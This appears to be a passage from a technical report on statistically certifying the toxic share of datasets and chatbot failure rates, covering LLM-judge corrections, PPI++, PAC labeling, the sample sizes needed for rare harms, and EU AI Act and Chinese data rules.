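Comparisons based on a model that has passed can also be wrong. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used the original test to justify having Gemini 3 Flash score answers to questions, some of which contained false assumptions. They then compared the average scores of different methods for producing the answers. A pass supports the choice of judge, but the comparison also requires the judge to make similar errors for each method, which the test doesn't check.

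## What would it take to certify an evaluation or a dataset?

A certificate is a statement that a defined quantity, such as the toxic share of a dataset or the failure rate of a chatbot, lies below a limit with a stated confidence. "Our dataset is 99.9% safe" is not a certificate, because readers can't tell what the developer counted or how. A certificate for the corpus in the 2,000-document example would need at least these details:

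| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Population | Every document in version 3 of the corpus after filtering, each counted once |
| Property | Toxic under a published definition, according to most of three annotators |
| Limit | Below 6% |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Sampling and labeling | 2,000 random documents; annotators did not see the classifier's scores |
| Date | October 1, 2026; no earlier samples |

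If a certificate leaves one of these out, the developer can choose whichever version gives the best result, for example by deciding whether to count every copy of a text. The developer also has to fix the limit before seeing the labels and disclose any earlier samples, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one passes by chance.

The 95% means that a dataset at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of certified datasets are below the limit. Suppose developers submit 1,000 datasets, of which 900 are exactly at the limit and 100 are far below it. About 45 of the 900 would pass by luck, along with nearly all of the 100, so about 31% of the certificates would be false.

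### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe how to certify a language model using a judge and a small human-labeled sample. Their test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit unless the data make this implausible. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge labels the same ones. This gives estimates of the judge's recall R and its false positive rate F.
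2. The auditor calculates the share that the judge would flag if the model were exactly at the limit L. This converted limit is c = F + (R − F) × L.
3. The judge labels a much larger random sample of N answers.
4. The model passes if the flagged share is below c − 1.645 × standard error, where

standard error = √[c(1 − c)/N + L²R(1 − R)/n₁ + (1 − L)²F(1 − F)/n₀]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers that people found. The three terms are those in the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. With the factor 1.645, a model whose failure rate is at the limit has about a 5% chance of being certified.

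Suppose the 2,000 documents in the earlier example were a chatbot's answers, and the toxic ones were its failures. Recall is 70%, the false positive rate is 2.63%, and the judge flags 6.3% of a very large sample. If the limit is 7%, the converted limit is 7.35%, and the chatbot passes because the flagged share is below the required 6.58%. If the limit is 6%, the chatbot fails because the flagged share would have to be below 5.95%.

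The human labels alone would have been enough to certify the 6% limit. The lowest limit that each method could support is:

- 5.8% for PPI++
- 5.9% for the human labels alone
- 6.6% for the test with the judge

Part of the gap comes from the different estimates (5.2%, 5.0% and 5.4%), and part comes from the test having the wider margin of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test is less likely than PPI-based methods to certify a good model. They accept this because the test reports the judge's recall and false positive rate, which help an auditor choose a better judge.

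A model below the limit can still fail the test. With 2,000 human labels, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 5% would pass a test with a 6% limit only about 60% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% would take about 3,300 human labels, or roughly 2,000 with PPI++.

The test is unsuitable for very rare failures. It relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is poor when people find only a few failures. If they find none, the auditor can't estimate the judge's recall at all, though the rule of three still works.

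### Known and estimated judge errors

In simulations with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, Feng and colleagues found that every practical method did worse than a test that used the judge's exact error rates. They call this difference the oracle gap.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive formulas that show how large the gap can be. If the auditor knows the judge's error rates exactly, the sample efficiency factor is

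factor = 1 + (N/n) × ρ²

where n is the number of human labels. With 2,000 human labels, a million judge labels and a ρ² of 0.38, the factor is about 192, so the combined data are as good as 384,000 human labels. When the auditor has to estimate the error rates from the same 2,000 answers, the data are worth only about 3,200.

Auditors who borrow error rates from an earlier study to avoid this problem risk using rates that are badly wrong, as Fiedler's experiments showed. In this example, a false positive rate that was off by 0.2 percentage points would shift the estimate by 0.3 points, more than four times the margin of error the auditor would report.

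Shen and colleagues propose a compromise called constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the failure rate, recall and false positive rate that together make all the human and judge labels most likely. It restricts recall and the false positive rate to set bounds, which by default are 75% intervals calculated from the human-labeled sample.

In the 2,000-answer example, the bounds would be about 64–75% for recall and 2.3–3.1% for the false positive rate. Without bounds, the most likely values are 71% and 2.8%. Both are inside the bounds, so the method gives 5.2%, the same estimate as PPI++. The bounds matter more when there are few human labels and the unbounded estimates can be far off.

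On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot answers, the method had up to about 9% lower squared error than PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped the items by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on the answers. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

The method is better suited to making a best guess than to certifying an evaluation or dataset. Its 9% lower squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, and the method adds some bias. If the auditor fixes the error rates at wrong values, collecting more data won't remove that bias. The theory also doesn't cover bounds calculated from the same labels used in the estimate, although these bounds worked well in the experiments.

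### Do corrected evaluations give the right answer?

Many evaluations compare models or prompts instead of testing one model against a limit. Arawjo built the software package evalstats for such comparisons. It contains nine standard statistical tests, such as the t-test, and uses PPI++ to correct them for the judge's errors.

To check the corrections, Arawjo simulated 2,046 scenarios per test, all with no real difference to find, and ran each scenario 200 times. The scenarios differed in the judge's bias, its random errors and the number of human labels. The corrected tests found false differences at about the intended rate of 5%, while ordinary tests on the uncorrected judge scores often found many more. These results apply when the items for human labeling are a random sample.

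Uncorrected scores could show false differences even when the judge agreed closely with people. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because random errors lower agreement but also make a judge's bias harder to detect, so a consistent judge with a small bias produces statistically significant results more often. For yes-or-no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce false differences 37% of the time.

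Arawjo found the same problem in real data. Six language models from different developers rated 860 essays by US students who were learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between them (p = 0.47). On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models' average ratings agreed fairly well with the raters' (kappa = 0.66). But an ordinary test on the models' ratings found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the models overrated essays about being busy.

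After the test was corrected with the 120 human-rated essays, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random selections of essays for human rating, the corrected test found a false difference 5.0% of the time. The judges' ratings helped modestly, making 30 human ratings per topic as good as about 47.

PPI understates uncertainty when a judge agrees perfectly with a small sample of human labels. If the judge matches all 30 labels, PPI estimates its error rate as zero and makes no allowance for mistakes on other items. By the rule of three, the judge could still be wrong on up to about 10% of them. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labeled sample, one false alarm and one miss. With ordinary PPI and yes-or-no labels, this would give a margin of about ±9 percentage points instead of zero.

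Arawjo's reporting checklist adds several details to the ones a certificate already needs:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings
- how the developer built and tested the judge, and whether any of the study's human labels played a part
- who the human raters were, how well they agreed and how their ratings were combined
- the squared correlation between the judge and the human raters
- the correction method, the interval and the number of human labels that the combined data are worth

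*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) applied PPI++ to search results to estimate Precision@4, the share of a query's top four results that are relevant. Because people and LLM judges label individual results but Precision@4 describes a whole query, the method uses the judge's probability that each result is relevant to calculate the query's expected precision. It then corrects the average over all queries.

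On a public dataset of shopping searches, adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human-labeled ones reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, about what 48 human-labeled queries would give. Adding only 3,000 judged queries gave almost the same result, because the remaining uncertainty came from the small human sample. With a standard error of 3.5 points, a measured precision of 80% would support certifying only that precision is above 74%.

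The method did better at choosing between systems. Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 judge labels to rank three versions of a commercial search engine, which the uncorrected judge scores couldn't separate. A test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the best version raised daily sales by about 4%. This is one success with three systems, and it supports the ranking rather than the precision figures. Divekar warns that the correction could fail if the human-labeled queries are older than the rest or differ from them in other ways.

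### Limits on harmful content and limits on wrong labels

A dataset certificate can state an upper limit on the share of the data that is harmful or on the share of its labels that are wrong. To set a limit on harmful content, an auditor can have people label a random sample, then use the rule of three if they find no harmful items or an ordinary confidence limit if they find some. This method assumes that the sample comes from exactly the population that the certificate covers and that the human labels are correct, but it requires no assumptions about any classifier.

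Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, provide the other kind of guarantee. Their method combines labels from an AI model with labels from experts so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a chosen share of the final labels is wrong. With a tolerance of 5% wrong labels, it works as follows:

1. The model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
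2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, the auditor uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the share of the dataset that is at or below the cutoff and has a wrong label.
4. The auditor takes the lowest cutoff at which this upper limit exceeds 5%. Experts label every item at or above that cutoff, and the other items keep the model's labels.

To prove this, let u be the lowest cutoff at which the true share of wrong labels exceeds 5%. The final dataset can break the guarantee only if the auditor chooses a cutoff of u or higher. To do that, the auditor must have calculated an upper limit of 5% or less at u, which is below the true share there. A valid upper limit falls below the true share at most 5% of the time. Only the upper limit at u matters, so the auditor doesn't need to correct for testing many cutoffs.

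The guarantee requires correct expert labels, a random sample with known selection probabilities and a valid method for calculating the upper limit. It still holds if the model is inaccurate or the uncertainty scores are poor, but experts then have to label more items.

Candès and colleagues tested the method with a tolerance of 5% on datasets that experts had already labeled. GPT-4o labeled the texts, and an older image classifier labeled the ImageNet photographs.

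| Dataset | Wrong labels from the model alone | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% |
| ImageNet photographs | 22% | 60% |

The final labels met the 5% tolerance in at least 95% of the 1,000 runs on each of these datasets. Under a simpler rule, experts labeled only the items with an uncertainty of at least 10%. This saved 63% of the expert labels on the global warming headlines but left about 10% of the labels wrong. On the news articles, the saving rose to 42% when the team trained a program to choose between the labels of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article. Newer models would probably save more expert labels.

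The guarantee covers the dataset as a whole, as *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) also points out. If 5% of the documents are in one language, every label in that language could be wrong without breaking a guarantee of at most 5% error.

When harmful content is rare, a program can also meet a limit on wrong labels without detecting any of it. Labeling every document in the invented corpus "harmless" would easily meet the 5% tolerance.

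An auditor can convert a limit on wrong labels into a limit on toxic content, because the true toxic share is at most the labeled toxic share plus the share of wrong labels. If 1% of the documents are labeled toxic and at most 5% of all labels are wrong, then at most 6% of the documents are toxic. To show this way that fewer than 1 in 10,000 documents are toxic, the auditor would also have to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 labels are wrong. That would take at least 30,000 expert labels, as many as measuring the toxic share directly.

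The method of Candès and colleagues is therefore useful for datasets in which the labels themselves matter, such as the training labels for a toxicity classifier. It is less practical for a whole web corpus. Even if it reduced expert labeling by 60%, experts would still have to read 400 million documents in a corpus of a billion.

### Fifty categories in twenty languages

A developer might want to certify that each of 50 kinds of harmful content makes up less than 1 in 10,000 documents in each of 20 languages. This gives 1,000 combinations, or cells. For all 1,000 statements to be true together with 95% confidence, the simplest approach is to allow each one a thousandth of the 5% risk. If people find nothing in a cell, the number of labels it needs follows from

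(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05/1,000
n ≈ ln(20,000)/0.0001 ≈ 99,000

Certifying a single cell with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 labels, and the joint statement requires only 3.3 times as many per cell. But 1,000 separate samples would require 99 million labels in total, which would take one person about 825 years of full-time work at a minute per label.

Many clean cells would still fail. If the true share in a cell were 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, a sample of 99,000 documents would contain at least one harmful document, and so fail the cell, 63% of the time. If one harmful document were allowed per sample, each cell would need a sample of about 125,000 documents.

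The human labels would also have to be extremely accurate. Annotators who wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless documents would produce about 200 false positives in every cell, so experts would have to check every flagged document. If the annotators catch only 90% of the harmful documents, each cell needs 110,000 labels instead of 99,000.

Using the same documents for several categories reduces the reading far more than any classifier could. Dobi and colleagues similarly use one daily sample at Pinterest for estimates by country, content age and the part of the site where people saw the content. The table gives the number of documents people would have to read in each design if they found nothing.

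| Design | Documents to read | Covered by the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sample for each cell | 99 million | Each category in each language |
| One sample per language, checked for all 50 categories | 2 million | Each category in each language |
| One sample per language, with a single limit for all harm | 1.2 million | All categories combined, in each language |
| One sample of the whole corpus | 30,000 | All categories combined, in the whole corpus |

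With one sample per language, people still have to answer 50 questions about each document, so two million documents would take much longer than two million minutes. The joint confidence still holds even though the categories share documents, because adding up the risks doesn't require independent samples.

The design with a single limit per language needs fewer documents because only 20 statements have to be true together. The claim is also stronger, because a limit on all harmful content combined also applies to each category. But a harmful document found in any category counts against the whole language, whereas with separate limits the developer could still certify the other 49 categories.

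The last design takes little work but can miss a high rate of harmful documents in one language. If a language makes up 0.5% of the corpus, 2% of the documents in that language could be harmful while the whole corpus stayed within the limit.

Oversampling documents with high classifier scores doesn't reduce the sample size needed for this kind of certificate, because the limit has to hold even if the classifier misses every harmful document. The earlier design drew half of its sample from flagged documents, so people read about half as many unflagged ones. The auditor would therefore need a sample almost twice as large to rule out harm among the unflagged documents.

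A language model could do most of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that labeling samples with one took about a fifteenth as long as human review and cost less than a tenth as much. At the speed Arnett and colleagues recorded for Llama, one graphics processor could label two million passages in about three days. If the model wrongly answered yes to 0.1% of the questions, people would have about 99,000 false positives to check, which is manageable.

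The certificate would then cover only content that the model recognizes. To show with the same joint confidence that the model catches at least 80% of the harmful documents in every cell, the auditor would need to test it on at least 45 harmful documents per cell, and the model would have to catch them all. If harmful documents were as common as the limit allows, finding 45 would take a random sample of about 450,000 documents. The auditor could use known examples instead, but these might not resemble the harmful documents in the corpus. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring a model's errors on a subsample from the same random design, because high-risk content may be harder to label than the content of an ordinary test set.

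None of the dataset audits described so far provides a certificate of this kind. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues counted words rather than harmful documents, and Minder and colleagues sampled only documents that a classifier had flagged, so neither audit establishes an upper limit on the harmful share of a whole dataset.

A limit of 1 in 10,000 would still allow 100,000 harmful documents in a corpus of a billion. A few hundred documents can alter a model, so a low share of harmful content is not enough to certify a dataset as harmless.

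### What the law asks of training data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates training data for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's text of *Article 10*, with the July 2026 amendments, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

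Developers also have to follow suitable practices for collecting, labeling and cleaning the data. They must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases. They must identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance.

Article 10 sets no limit on toxic content, no sample size and no confidence level. A developer could comply without a statistical certificate, and a certificate for toxicity alone would not establish that the data are representative or complete. The Commission's summary of the article says that the data must be "free of errors", but the summary is not legally binding and omits the article's qualification "to the best extent possible".

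Under *Article 113*, these duties will start to apply on December 2, 2027, for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028, for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. General-purpose AI models have a separate chapter, most of which has applied since August 2025. Article 10 would therefore matter for a web corpus mainly when a developer uses the corpus to build a high-risk system.

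A draft European standard, prEN 18284, could make the requirements more specific. It defines metrics and methods for assessing whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The standard is meant to cover training, validation and test data for any kind of AI.

China's rules come closer to a statistical certificate. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a 2024 technical document, defines a "sampling qualified rate" for training data, the percentage of sampled items that contain none of 31 listed safety risks. China's market regulator and standards agency issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025.

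Using one rate for all 31 risks resembles the design with a single limit for all harm. But the qualified rate is measured on a sample and doesn't set a limit for the whole dataset. If a developer found no risks in 1,000 random items, the qualified rate would be 100%, but the developer could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 items in the whole dataset contained a risk.
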